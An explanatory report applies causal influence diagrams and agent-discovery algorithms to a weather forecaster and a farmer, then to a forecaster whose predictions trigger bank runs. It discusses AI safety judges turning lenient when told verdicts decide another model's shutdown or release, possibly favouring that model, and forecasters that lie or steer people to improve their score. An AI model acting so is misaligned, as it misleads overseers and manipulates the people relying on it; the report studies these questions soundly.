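# Finding the Agent and the Objective in a Predictor-Plus-Human System with Causal Influence Diagrams

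## The question, and the diagrams used to answer it

A predictor-plus-human system pairs a component that only answers questions, called a predictor or oracle, with a person who acts on the answers, called an executor. For example, weather software issues a forecast each morning and affects the world in no other way. A farmer reads the forecast and decides whether to sow.

Over a season, the farmer and the software together get the seed into the ground on the right days, regularly enough to suggest an agent with an objective. It is less clear where in the system that agent is. The farmer wants a crop but may only be following the forecast, and the software determines what the farmer does even though it only produces words. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that humans can be almost perfect agents in some settings and as easy to manipulate as tools in others,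 and that goal-directed behaviour can emerge from an AI system whose parts are not agents.

The answer affects how engineers should test and fix the system. If the objective lies in the farmer, an engineer only needs to test the forecaster for accuracy, and anyone worried about the results should ask what the farmer wants. If it lies in the forecaster, the engineer also has to check whether the forecasts change when the consequences of the farmer's actions change, and any redesign should target the score that shaped the software. Testing either one alone would not reveal an objective that belongs only to the two together.

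Three tools can help answer the question, and all of them start from the same kind of diagram. Agent-discovery algorithms infer from experiments which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are meant to achieve. Graphical incentive analysis finds the variables that an agent has reason to influence to raise its utility. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better one can predict behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it is random.

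### The running example

Each day is rainy or dry with equal probability. The forecaster receives the actual weather as an input, with no measurement error. The farmer sees only the forecast. Seed does well if sown on a dry day, so it is better for the farmer to sow when the weather is dry and wait when it rains.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends on | Values in the plainest version |
|---|---|---|---|
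| S | the weather | nothing else in the model | rain or dry, probability 1/2 each |
| A | the forecast | S | "rain" or "dry" |
| H | the farmer's action | A | sow or wait |
| Y | whether the action suited the weather | S and H | 1 if it did, 0 if not |
| U | the farmer's utility | Y | equal to Y |
| R | the forecaster's score | S and A | 1 if the forecast matches the weather, 0 if not |

The last row differs in other versions of the pair, where R depends on what the farmer does or on how the day turns out, and the answer may change as a result. The papers behind the three tools use examples involving mice, robots, recommender systems and job applicants. The forecaster and farmer example, including the numbers below, is original to this report but applies the papers' definitions.

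### Structural causal models and interventions

Every diagram is based on a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define it as having four parts: exogenous variables, which stand for everything the model leaves out; endogenous variables, which the model describes; a function for each endogenous variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are the only source of randomness. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the second variable's function takes the first as an input.

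Suppose the forecaster always reports the truth and the farmer always follows the forecast. A coin toss outside the model determines S, A equals S, and H is "sow" exactly when A is "dry", so Y is 1 every day.

An intervention replaces one of these functions and leaves the rest alone. The notation do(A = rain) means deleting the forecaster's function and putting the constant "rain" in its place. This differs from seeing a forecast of rain. In the records, every day with a rain forecast has Y = 1, because it rained and the farmer waited. If someone forces the forecast to "rain" every morning, the farmer still waits, but it rains on only half the days, so Y is 1 only half the time. A counterfactual question is about one particular day. For example, if the day was dry and the farmer sowed, what would have happened had the forecast been "rain"? The farmer would have waited, and Y would have been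 0.

So the same forecast goes with a success rate of 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the question. Observation, intervention and counterfactual are the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) point out that each step up requires stricter assumptions about the model.

A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different one, rather than forcing the variable to a constant. For example, it could make the forecast right on only 80 per cent of days. If the farmer still follows the forecast, Y is also 1 on 80 per cent of days.

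### Decisions, utilities and best responses

That model took the behaviour of both parties as given, but an influence diagram leaves it open. In a causal influence diagram (CID), as Everitt and colleagues define it, arrows stand for cause and effect, and there are three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, have a fixed function. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, carry the numbers an agent tries to maximise and have no outgoing arrows. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, have no function until an agent picks one. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link and shows what the agent knows when choosing. The diagram has no arrow from S to H because the farmer does not know the weather.

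With more than one agent, the diagram becomes a game graph, in which each agent's decisions and utilities share a colour. The natural first drawing gives A and R one colour, H and U another, and leaves S and Y as chance nodes. But drawing A as a square already assumes that the forecaster is an agent, which is the question in dispute. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that errors in the model carry over into the safety analysis.

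A decision rule maps whatever the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The farmer has four rules that involve no chance: follow the forecast, do the opposite, always sow, always wait. An agent's policy consists of one decision rule for each of its decisions. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram turns back into an ordinary structural causal model, which determines each agent's expected utility.

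An agent's policy is a best response if no other policy would earn the agent more, given what the other agents do. Let q be the share of days on which the forecast is right. Following the forecast earns the farmer q on average, doing the opposite earns 1 − q, and ignoring it earns 1/2. The farmer's best response is to follow the forecast if q is above 1/2 and to do the opposite if q is below 1/2.

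So the farmer's best rule depends on the forecaster's rule, even though the farmer sees the forecast. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, found the same pattern in a small card game. One player sees a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. The second player needs to know the first player's decision rule to know what a bet reveals about the card. In Koller and Milch's terms, the second decision strategically relies on the first. The farmer's decision relies on the forecaster's in the same way, but the forecaster's doesn't rely on the farmer's. R compares the forecast with the weather, so the forecaster's best rule is to tell the truth whatever the farmer does with it.

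When every agent's policy is a best response to all the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The simplest version of the forecaster-and-farmer game has exactly one, in which the forecaster reports truthfully and the farmer follows the forecast. Some other games have equilibria that rest on empty threats. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes these by requiring best responses in every part of the game that can be solved on its own, including parts that play never reaches. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two warehouse robots. The first chooses whether to move quickly, which may break something, or slowly. The second sees this choice and decides whether to patrol for breakages. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols whatever the first does. But after a slow move there is nothing to repair, and the second robot would earn 5 by patrolling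 and 6 by staying put. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second robot patrols only after a quick move.

### Mechanism variables

An ordinary influence diagram cannot show that the farmer's rule depends on the forecaster's, because its arrows connect weather, forecasts and actions rather than rules. To represent this dependence, each ordinary variable gets one extra parent, called a mechanism variable and written with a tilde, which sets how that variable depends on its other causes. S̃ is the chance of rain, Ỹ is the relation between sowing, weather and success, R̃ is the scoring formula, and Ũ fixes how much the farmer values success. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the decision rule, so Ã is the forecaster's rule and H̃ is the farmer's. A graph that includes these variables and the arrows among them is called a mechanised causal graph.

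Most causal modelling assumes that mechanisms do not influence one another. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that links height to temperature stays the same. Agents break this assumption. Suppose the seed supplier changes the coating on the seed, and the new coating needs rain on the day of sowing. This changes Ỹ, and a farmer who knows about the change will start to sow when the forecast is "rain", so an arrow runs from Ỹ to H̃. Kenton and colleagues look for such arrows as evidence of agency, because they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

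A model has to allow for several rules being equally good. If the forecaster issues the same forecast every day, all four of the farmer's rules earn 1/2. Hammond and colleagues handle ties with a rationality relation, which assigns to each set of circumstances all the rules the agent might reasonably adopt. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that the agent has a fixed order of preference among tied rules, so that it never switches without a reason. Hammond and colleagues also assume that every agent knows the values of the game's parameters. That is a strong assumption about a farmer, who may have only a rough idea of what the new coating does.

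### Changes before and after the rules are chosen

In the seed example, the same physical change, a new coating, affects Y differently depending on whether the farmer knows about it. If the farmer learns of the coating in time, they reverse the old rule and Y stays at 1. Otherwise, they sow on dry days as before and Y falls to 0.

Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects spread along the arrows to the decision rules. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable after the rules are set.

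Their own example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. Going lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while getting a job raises either worker's payoff by 5. The firm's hiring system takes as input whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

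Suppose that someone forces the worker to attend university after both sides have settled their rules. The hiring rule stays the same, so the worker's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium the two were in. It can be as low as −3/2, the average cost of a degree that doesn't lead to a job, or as high as 7/2. Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this before it sets up the hiring system. A degree then carries no information about temperament, the best rule is to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4.

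Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction with repeated trials. A mechanism intervention applies to every trial, so a learner can adapt to it. Once learning has settled, an experimenter works out the resulting decision rule by observing many trials. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only a single trial after learning has settled, so the learner cannot adapt to it.

For machines, this raises the question of how much of their history the experimenter may replay. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, they count the training process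 as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. The same applies to a forecasting model with fixed weights, so a test for an objective behind its forecasts has to include retraining it under the changed conditions. A language model is a less clear case if its prompt describes the change, because its output may then shift without retraining.

### Where the formalism came from

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s and presents it as a replacement for awkward manipulations of decision trees. Their founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, appeared in a 1984 collection, and the journal *Decision Analysis* reprinted it in 2005. The arrows in these early diagrams did not have to be causal.

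Koller and Milch extended the diagrams to several agents in 2001 and later published a journal version under the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). Their aim was mainly computational. In one test, 34 landowners along a new road each choose what to build, a game whose full tree has 3<sup>68</sup> end points. Their algorithm split the game up according to which decisions rely on which, and solved it in about an hour and 21 minutes.

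Influence diagrams were meant to help people decide well. In AI safety, Everitt and colleagues used them to predict how a trained system will behave, which is why they required the arrows to be causal. Hammond, Fox and colleagues worked on equilibrium concepts for the multi-agent version in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021). Their 2023 paper combined the causal and game-theoretic approaches in models they call causal games, and added the mechanised form. The statistician Philip Dawid had drawn parameter variables similar to mechanism variables in 2002, but Kenton and colleagues note that he did not consider links among them. Kenton and colleagues' own variant drops the labels "decision" and "utility" from the starting model, so that experiments can supply them.

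### Three places the objective could be

Telling the candidate answers apart also requires terminal edges. A terminal edge is an arrow between mechanisms showing that a decision rule responds to a variable for its own sake, not for what that variable leads to. The discovery algorithms treat the variable at the tail of the edge as a utility and the variable at its head as a decision.

If the objective lies in the human, a terminal edge runs from Ũ to H̃, and Ã has no incoming arrow from the mechanism of H or of anything that H affects. The forecaster may still have an aim, but only to make its forecasts match the weather. A new seed coating would change what the farmer does but not the forecasts.

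If it lies in the model, arrows run into Ã from H̃ and Ỹ, and the terminal edge into Ã starts from a utility downstream of Y. The forecasts then change when the farmer's habits change or when the field responds differently to sowing. In the extreme case, H̃ has no incoming arrows. The farmer does what the forecast suggests regardless of what happens, and H becomes a chance node between the forecast and the field.

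The third candidate is the coupling between them, which is harder to draw. An arrow between Ã and H̃ is a kind of coupling, but it is a weak sign of a shared objective. Even the simplest version of the pair has such an arrow, because the farmer's best rule depends on how often the forecast is right. The modeller can get stronger evidence by merging A and H into a single decision about what the pair does given the weather. Suppose that no terminal edge leaves the mechanism of Y, or of anything downstream of Y, while the two decisions are separate, but that one does after they are merged. Then the pair treats the state of the field as a goal, although neither component does so alone.

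## A forecaster whose score does not depend on what the person does

In the simplest version of the pair, the forecaster's score R compares the forecast with the weather, and the farmer's actions cannot change the score. The obvious guess is that the farmer's objective is a good crop and the forecaster's, if it has one, is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues' method, extended to this pair, should reach the same answer from experiments, without anyone first labelling the decisions and utilities.

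Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph and marks the terminal edges. Algorithm 2 then uses those edges to label decisions and utilities, producing a game graph.

### Finding the arrows

Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To test whether the weather directly affects the farmer's action, the experimenter fixes every other variable, including the forecast, and changes only the weather. The farmer cannot see the weather, so the action stays the same and the graph gets no arrow from S to H. If the experimenter fixes the weather and changes the forecast, the action changes, so the graph gets an arrow from A to H.

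The procedure repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanism variables. It draws an arrow for a pair if it finds a difference under at least one setting of the fixed variables. The forecaster and farmer example has six ordinary variables and six mechanism variables, so there are 132 ordered pairs.

A reader of Kenton and colleagues' summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, asked how much computation the algorithm needs. Kenton guessed that the amount grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, the algorithm may have to try every combination of values for the other ten variables, which is 1,024 combinations even if each variable has only two values. The full procedure is therefore practical only for small systems or simulations that run quickly, although Kenton and colleagues mention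 faster discovery methods that rely on extra assumptions.

### Separating goals from means

An arrow into the farmer's decision rule may come from a goal, such as the payoff from a good crop, or from a means to it, such as the seed coating. The experimenter uses structural mechanism interventions to find the terminal edges, which mark the goals. Each intervention changes a variable's mechanism so that none of the variable's usual causes affect it. For example, the experimenter could pay the farmer a flat fee, so that U no longer depends on Y. Because the intervention is on a mechanism, the farmer learns about the fee before choosing a rule.

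An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting the variables it feeds into.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting the variables it feeds into.

Cutting off W's effects rules out variables that matter only as a means to something else. A farmer on a flat fee has no reason to care about the coating, so the arrow from Ỹ to H̃ is not terminal. Cutting off V's effects rules out variables that respond without a purpose. For example, a wetter climate changes how soil drains over decades, and it would do so even if nothing depended on the soil.

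Algorithm 2 then labels one end of each terminal edge as a utility and the other as a decision. The remaining variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities get the same colour if a chain of terminal edges connects them, whichever way the edges point.

### A forecaster with fixed weights

Suppose the forecaster's weights no longer change and its forecasts are right on 90 per cent of days, whether rainy or dry. The farmer's best rule is to follow the forecasts, which earns 0.9 on average.

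The experimenter cuts the accuracy to 10 per cent and gives the farmer time to notice. A forecast that is wrong nine times out of ten is as informative as one that is right nine times out of ten, so the farmer does the opposite of what it suggests and again earns 0.9. Because the farmer responds differently to the forecast when its accuracy changes, there is an arrow from Ã to H̃.

Next, the experimenter leaves the accuracy at 10 per cent and reverses the farmer's payoffs, perhaps through an insurance policy that pays only for badly timed decisions. The farmer now does best by timing decisions badly, and so goes back to following the forecast. Because the farmer's behaviour changes with the payoffs, there is an arrow from Ũ to H̃.

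The table gives the results of other changes, each made separately. In the farmer's column, the experimenter holds the forecasts at 90 per cent accuracy. The last column is for when the experimenter also retrains the forecaster.

| Change | Farmer's best rule | Forecaster with fixed weights | Forecaster retrained to maximise R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Follow the forecast | Right on 90% of days | Tells the truth |
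| Farmer's payoffs reversed | Do the opposite | No change | No change |
| New coating, so that seed needs rain | Do the opposite | No change | No change |
| Chance of rain cut to 5% | Always sow | No change | No change |
| Farmer forced to do the opposite of the forecast | Set by the experimenter | No change | No change |
| Score reversed, so that mismatches earn 1 | No change | No change | Reports the opposite of the weather |

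Four arrows therefore run into H̃, from S̃, Ã, Ỹ and Ũ, but only the one from Ũ is terminal. Nothing depends on U, so there are no effects to cut off, and the farmer still responds to the payoffs. If the crop stops depending on what the farmer does, this response disappears, as the definition requires. The arrow from Ã is not terminal because cutting off the forecast's effects means making the farmer ignore it, so the farmer no longer responds to its accuracy.

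No arrows run into Ã. The algorithm finds one agent, the farmer, with decision H and utility U. The forecast is a chance variable, like the weather. The score is also a chance variable, because nothing responds to it.

A more recent definition gives the same result for the forecaster. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define a variable as an agent with a given utility function if its rule is rational for that function however the other mechanisms are set. Every variable meets this definition for some utility function, because any behaviour is optimal when all outcomes have the same utility. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

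The extra condition matters for very good forecasters. A forecaster with fixed weights that was right every day would match the weather as closely as possible under every setting, so it would fit the objective of accuracy perfectly. But it would not be a non-trivial agent, because changing what was rewarded would not change its forecasts.

### The same forecaster with its training included

Now the experimenter retrains the forecaster after every change. Ã then stands for the rule that training produces, which responds only to what the score rewards. If the score rewards mismatches, for example, training produces a forecaster that reports rain on dry days and dry weather on rainy days.

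The arrow from R̃ to Ã is terminal. Nothing depends on R, and Ã stops responding to R̃ if the score stops depending on the forecast. The chance of rain makes no difference to Ã, because the forecaster receives the actual weather as an input. If the forecaster relied on a faulty instrument instead, the chance of rain would matter, since the best report after an ambiguous reading depends on how common rain is.

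Algorithm 2 now finds two agents, one with decision A and utility R and the other with decision H and utility U. An ordinary mechanism arrow runs from Ã to H̃, but the agents get different colours because no chain of terminal edges connects them.

The experimenter needs to hold everything else fixed. Suppose someone reverses the score and lets both sides adapt. The forecaster learns to report the opposite of the weather, and the farmer learns to do the opposite of the forecast. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the farmer responds to the scoring formula. If the forecaster's rule is held fixed, the farmer's rule stays the same when the score is reversed, so the diagram has no arrow from the scoring formula to the farmer's rule.

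The two objectives usually lead to the same forecasts. The most informative experiment for telling them apart is to force the farmer to do the opposite of every forecast. If the forecaster is truthful, every day then turns out badly. A forecaster retrained for a good crop would start to lie, so that the farmer would sow on dry days again. Retraining for R would not make the forecaster lie.

### Predicting the arrows from the diagram

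Someone who already has a game graph can work out the mechanism arrows without experiments by using s-reachability, a test Koller and Milch devised to find which other decisions matter to a given decision. Hammond and colleagues also give graphical criteria for other kinds of variable.

A variable V matters to a decision D, or is "s-reachable" from D, if an imaginary extra cause added to V could carry information about the agent's utilities downstream of D, once the agent knows its observations and its choice. Information can pass along a path of arrows in either direction. Where two arrows on the path point into the same variable, information passes only if the agent knows that variable or something downstream of it. Any other variable along the path blocks information if the agent knows it.

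We can test whether the forecaster's rule matters to the farmer by adding an extra cause to A. The arrows from this cause and from the weather both point into A. Because the farmer knows the forecast, information passes from the extra cause through A to the weather, and from there to Y and U. This is the same strategic reliance as in Koller and Milch's card game.

We can test whether the farmer's rule matters to the forecaster by adding an extra cause to H and checking whether an open path connects it to R. One path goes back through the forecast, but it is closed because the arrows from the extra cause and the forecast meet head to head at H, the farmer's action, which the forecaster does not observe. The other path goes through Y and is closed because the arrows from H and S meet head to head there, and the forecaster does not observe Y either. So no arrow runs from H̃ to Ã.

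Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the mechanism arrows into a decision come from exactly the s-reachable variables. A terminal edge runs into the decision from a utility of the same agent whenever a directed path leads from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities. Algorithm 3 uses these facts to turn a game graph into a mechanised graph, and applying Algorithm 2 to the result recovers the original game graph. Starting from a mechanised graph, applying Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3 also recovers the original if every mechanism with an incoming arrow has an incoming terminal edge.

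A designer can therefore draw the intended system, predict its mechanism arrows and test the predictions by experiment. If the designer of this forecaster found an arrow from H̃ to Ã, the drawing would be wrong, and the designer should first check whether the score depends on what the farmer does.

### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 1, if the real system is a causal game that satisfies five assumptions, the full procedure (Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2) returns the correct game graph, including its labels and colours.

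| Assumption | What it requires | For the forecaster and the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If one links each decision to those of its own agent's utilities that it can affect, each connected group is exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility | A links to R, and H links to U |
| 2 | After any mechanism interventions, every agent plays a best response in every situation it could face | The farmer learns of every change and finds the best rule, and training always finds the rule with the highest score |
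| 3 | Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules | Neither side switches rules when nothing is at stake |
| 4 | Terminal edges run only into decisions | No physical process produces the same pattern |
| 5 | Mechanism interventions can make a variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way | The experimenter can make the forecaster lie, or make seed grow only if sown in the rain |

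In the proof for decisions, the experimenter makes every variable on the path from a decision to its utility copy the one before. For the farmer, sowing then always yields a utility of 1 and waiting a utility of 0, so the farmer always sows. If the experimenter reverses the last step, the farmer always waits. This change in the farmer's decision rule reveals the terminal edge. Conversely, a variable that is not a utility can affect an agent's expected utility only through the variables it feeds into, so once the experimenter has cut those off, the agent has no reason to respond.

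Assumption 1 holds here but fails for some other pairs, such as a predictor and a person who share a utility. Assumption 3 needs care with neural networks, because two training runs can produce different rules that score equally well. An experimenter who compared single runs could mistake that variation for a response.

Assumption 2 is the most demanding. A farmer who follows the forecast purely out of habit violates it, and then no arrows run into H̃. If the forecaster also has fixed weights, the algorithm finds no agents, even though the farmer still plants on the right days.

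Even when the full set of assumptions does not hold, Kenton and colleagues expect Algorithm 2 to find any decision that meets weaker conditions. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on a causal path to it, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make interventions that change the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions, the algorithm may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

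### Why the training process counts

Whether the forecaster counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter may retrain it, just as Kenton and colleagues' answer for a thermostat depends on whether its designers count as part of the system. They reason that an agent acts as it does because of what its action will bring about. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this condition, because it would have been the same size had the pipe been wider. A thermostat on the wall is as inflexible as the rock, but its designers would have built it differently if its actions had different effects. They argue that much of the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from the process that created them.

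Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, objected in a comment on the online summary that the method works once someone has divided the variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms, but a physical system does not come already divided that way. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He thinks the definition is more useful for showing how hard agents are to identify than for identifying them in practice.

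Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, because it would have been different had humans evolved in a different world. The same goes for the ant. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which would include humans and can adapt without further evolution, design or training.

Everitt pointed to an appendix that derives the division of variables from repetition. In its example, an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. The algorithm's rule in the second round depends on the first round's reward, which depended on how rewards worked. If a modeller leaves out the first round's choice and reward, a direct arrow remains from the reward mechanism to the later rule. The modeller then merges each first-round mechanism with its second-round counterpart. This answers much of Carey's objection for a farmer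 who learns from one day to the next, but it helps less with a reflex, whose repeated trials took place over evolutionary time.

It also leaves open how much of the history to include. Suppose the firm behind the forecaster chose the score R because its customers are farmers who need accurate forecasts. If farmers came to need something else, the firm might change the score. An experimenter who counts the firm as part of the process would find an arrow from Ũ to R̃, and the forecaster would then respond indirectly to what farmers want. The narrower boundary, which includes the training run but not the firm, is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what the existing score will produce.

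*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also does not count a thermostat as an agent, because a thermostat cannot adapt when its actions start to have different outcomes. However, the paper treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how well a system can adapt.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

If a language model changes its answers when a prompt describes new consequences, it looks more like one of Everitt's proper agents than like a thermostat, even though its weights stay fixed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results.

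Models adapt most clearly when the prompt lists the payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play a game against an unseen opponent. The model chooses Top or Bottom, and the opponent chooses Left or Right. Foster set the prize for Top against Left at 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount and kept the other prizes the same. If the opponent is equally likely to choose either side, Top's average prize is the same as Bottom's when the multiple is 2 and three times as large when it is 8.

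At a multiple of 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies when they could reason first, although the prompt did not tell them to maximise their earnings. At a multiple of 2, they nearly always picked whichever action was listed first, much as Assumption 3 supposes that agents break ties. Leave-one-out discovery keeps the opponent's rule fixed, and the best response to a fixed opponent can change with the prize. Game theorists would still count the models' response to the prize as a mistake, because in equilibrium a larger prize should change only the opponent's behaviour.

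Models adapt much less when they have to weigh the stakes against their own uncertainty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure, but models still answered almost every question. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, they made the best choice given their stated confidence between 12 and 62 per cent of the time.

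Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same insensitivity in small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. Within that format, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In a separate test, the models barely responded to the threshold even when told how likely their answer was to be correct. Moon notes that four larger frontier models did better in earlier work, abstaining more as the threshold rose, though they would still have scored higher at the stricter thresholds by always abstaining.

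*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models' decisions to consult an outside source depend on both how doing so affects their score and how those effects are presented. Models chose better when shown the expected score of each option, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working out what the stakes imply. Foster's simple payoff table makes this easy.

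An unannounced change is harder still to adapt to. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave models a decision task with a hidden rule that changed partway through. One factor stopped mattering, another began to matter, and a third reversed its effect. The models could choose cases to test and see what each action would earn. On a 100-point measure of how well they identified what had changed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64, GPT-6 Sol 48 and GPT-6 Luna 10. Luna had almost always followed the printed prizes in Foster's game. The tasks differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that the same model can pass or fail an adaptation test depending on how it learns of the change. Even a warning may not be enough. In *AutoEnv* (2025), the older Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason about the possibility that symbols had swapped meanings, but often failed to act on it.

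An automated judge is closer to the forecaster, because it only issues verdicts and others act on them. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three models to judge whether another AI model's responses were safe. Some prompts included a sentence about the consequences, for example that low scores would lead to the other model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. Most of the resulting shifts in verdicts were towards leniency. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline responses fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent when it was told that high scores would lead to release.

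Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. They conclude that the judges' leniency reflects a trained tendency to avoid conflict, not reasoning about consequences. But lenient verdicts would spare the evaluated model from retraining and shutdown and get it released, so the results equally fit a judge that favours that model. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell the judge that high scores lead to shutdown. A judge that favours the evaluated model should then become stricter, while one that softens whenever the stakes are high should stay lenient.

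Algorithm 1 would add an arrow in either case, because it adds one whenever the verdicts change, whether or not the change serves a purpose. Theorem 1 avoids this problem by assuming that agents respond optimally, but current language models often do not. With these models, an experimenter has to check both whether the model responds and in which direction.

The modeller must also decide whether the prompt is an input to a fixed rule or part of what sets the rule. If it is an input, a model that changes its answer when the prompt describes new payoffs is still applying the same rule, just as the farmer does on hearing a different forecast. Ã then has no incoming arrows, and the model is not an agent. If the description of the payoffs counts as a mechanism intervention, the same behaviour makes the model an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises this objection in a general form,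 pointing out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can find an agent in a causal model that includes mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them.

For a language model in the forecaster's role, the second reading is more useful because it matches how a user would discover an unwanted objective. The experimenter would tell the model that its score depends only on accuracy and that the farmer now does the opposite of every forecast. If the forecasts stay truthful, that is evidence of two agents with separate objectives. If the model starts to lie, the experimenter would tell it that the crop no longer depends on what the farmer does. If the lies then stop, that would suggest the model was lying for the sake of the crop.

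None of the experiments above tests a forecaster together with a person who acts on its forecasts. Retraining on past weather also would not guarantee that the forecaster doesn't use its influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a model trained entirely on historical data could still begin to do so once it knows that its predictions affect the outcome.

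## A forecaster scored on outcomes that its answers change

The farmer's forecaster cannot change the weather by forecasting it, so influencing the farmer does not improve its score. Forecasts about people, however, can often change the outcomes they predict. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. The prediction becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy because it makes investors lose confidence, which bankrupts the company. A forecast can also defeat itself, for example when traders act on a predicted share price and their trades move the price away from it.

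### A bank that fails because of a forecast

Suppose a forecaster predicts each week whether a bank will "fail" or "survive". Depositors read the forecast and either rush to withdraw their money, which is a run, or leave it in the bank. For simplicity, assume the bank fails exactly when there is a run. A is the forecast, H is what the depositors do, Y is whether the bank fails, and R is the forecaster's score, which is 1 if the forecast matches Y and 0 if not. The numbers below extend the bankruptcy example and do not come from the paper.

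If the forecaster publishes "fail", the chance of a run is 90 per cent. If it publishes "survive", the chance is 30 per cent, so the bank survives 70 per cent of the time. The forecaster therefore scores 0.9 on average for "fail" and 0.7 for "survive". If it is trained to maximise R, it publishes "fail", although publishing "survive" would usually save the bank.

Suppose the government promises to guarantee deposits at any bank for which the forecaster publishes "fail". Depositors then have little reason to run after that forecast, and the chance that they do drops to 20 per cent. "Fail" now earns only 0.2, so retraining produces a forecaster that publishes "survive".

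The forecaster's rule changed because the depositors' rule did, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from H̃ to Ã that was absent in the farmer's case. This arrow is not terminal, because if the central bank replaces whatever depositors withdraw, runs no longer affect the bank and the forecaster stops responding to the depositors' habits. Only the arrow from R̃ is terminal, so the discovery algorithms still identify accuracy as the forecaster's objective.

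The two forecasts alone would not have shown this, because a forecaster trained to make the bank fail would also publish "fail" before the guarantee and "survive" after it. With the guarantee in place, "survive" gives the higher chance of failure, at 30 per cent. An experimenter could tell the two forecasters apart by withdrawing the guarantee and making "survive" more reassuring, so that it leads to a run only 5 per cent of the time. The accurate forecaster would then publish "survive", which would earn 0.95, while the destructive one would publish "fail".

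### Two definitions of an incentive to influence

Even with accuracy as its objective, the forecaster may have reason to influence the depositors as a means to it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues' first attempt to define such reasons was the intervention incentive. An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable X if it could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing X's function as well as its own policy:

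max over π and g of E[U | π, g] > max over π of E[U | π]

Here π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X. If the bank's forecaster could also set the depositors' rule, it could score 1 instead of 0.9 by making them run every time it published "fail". It therefore has an intervention incentive on H.

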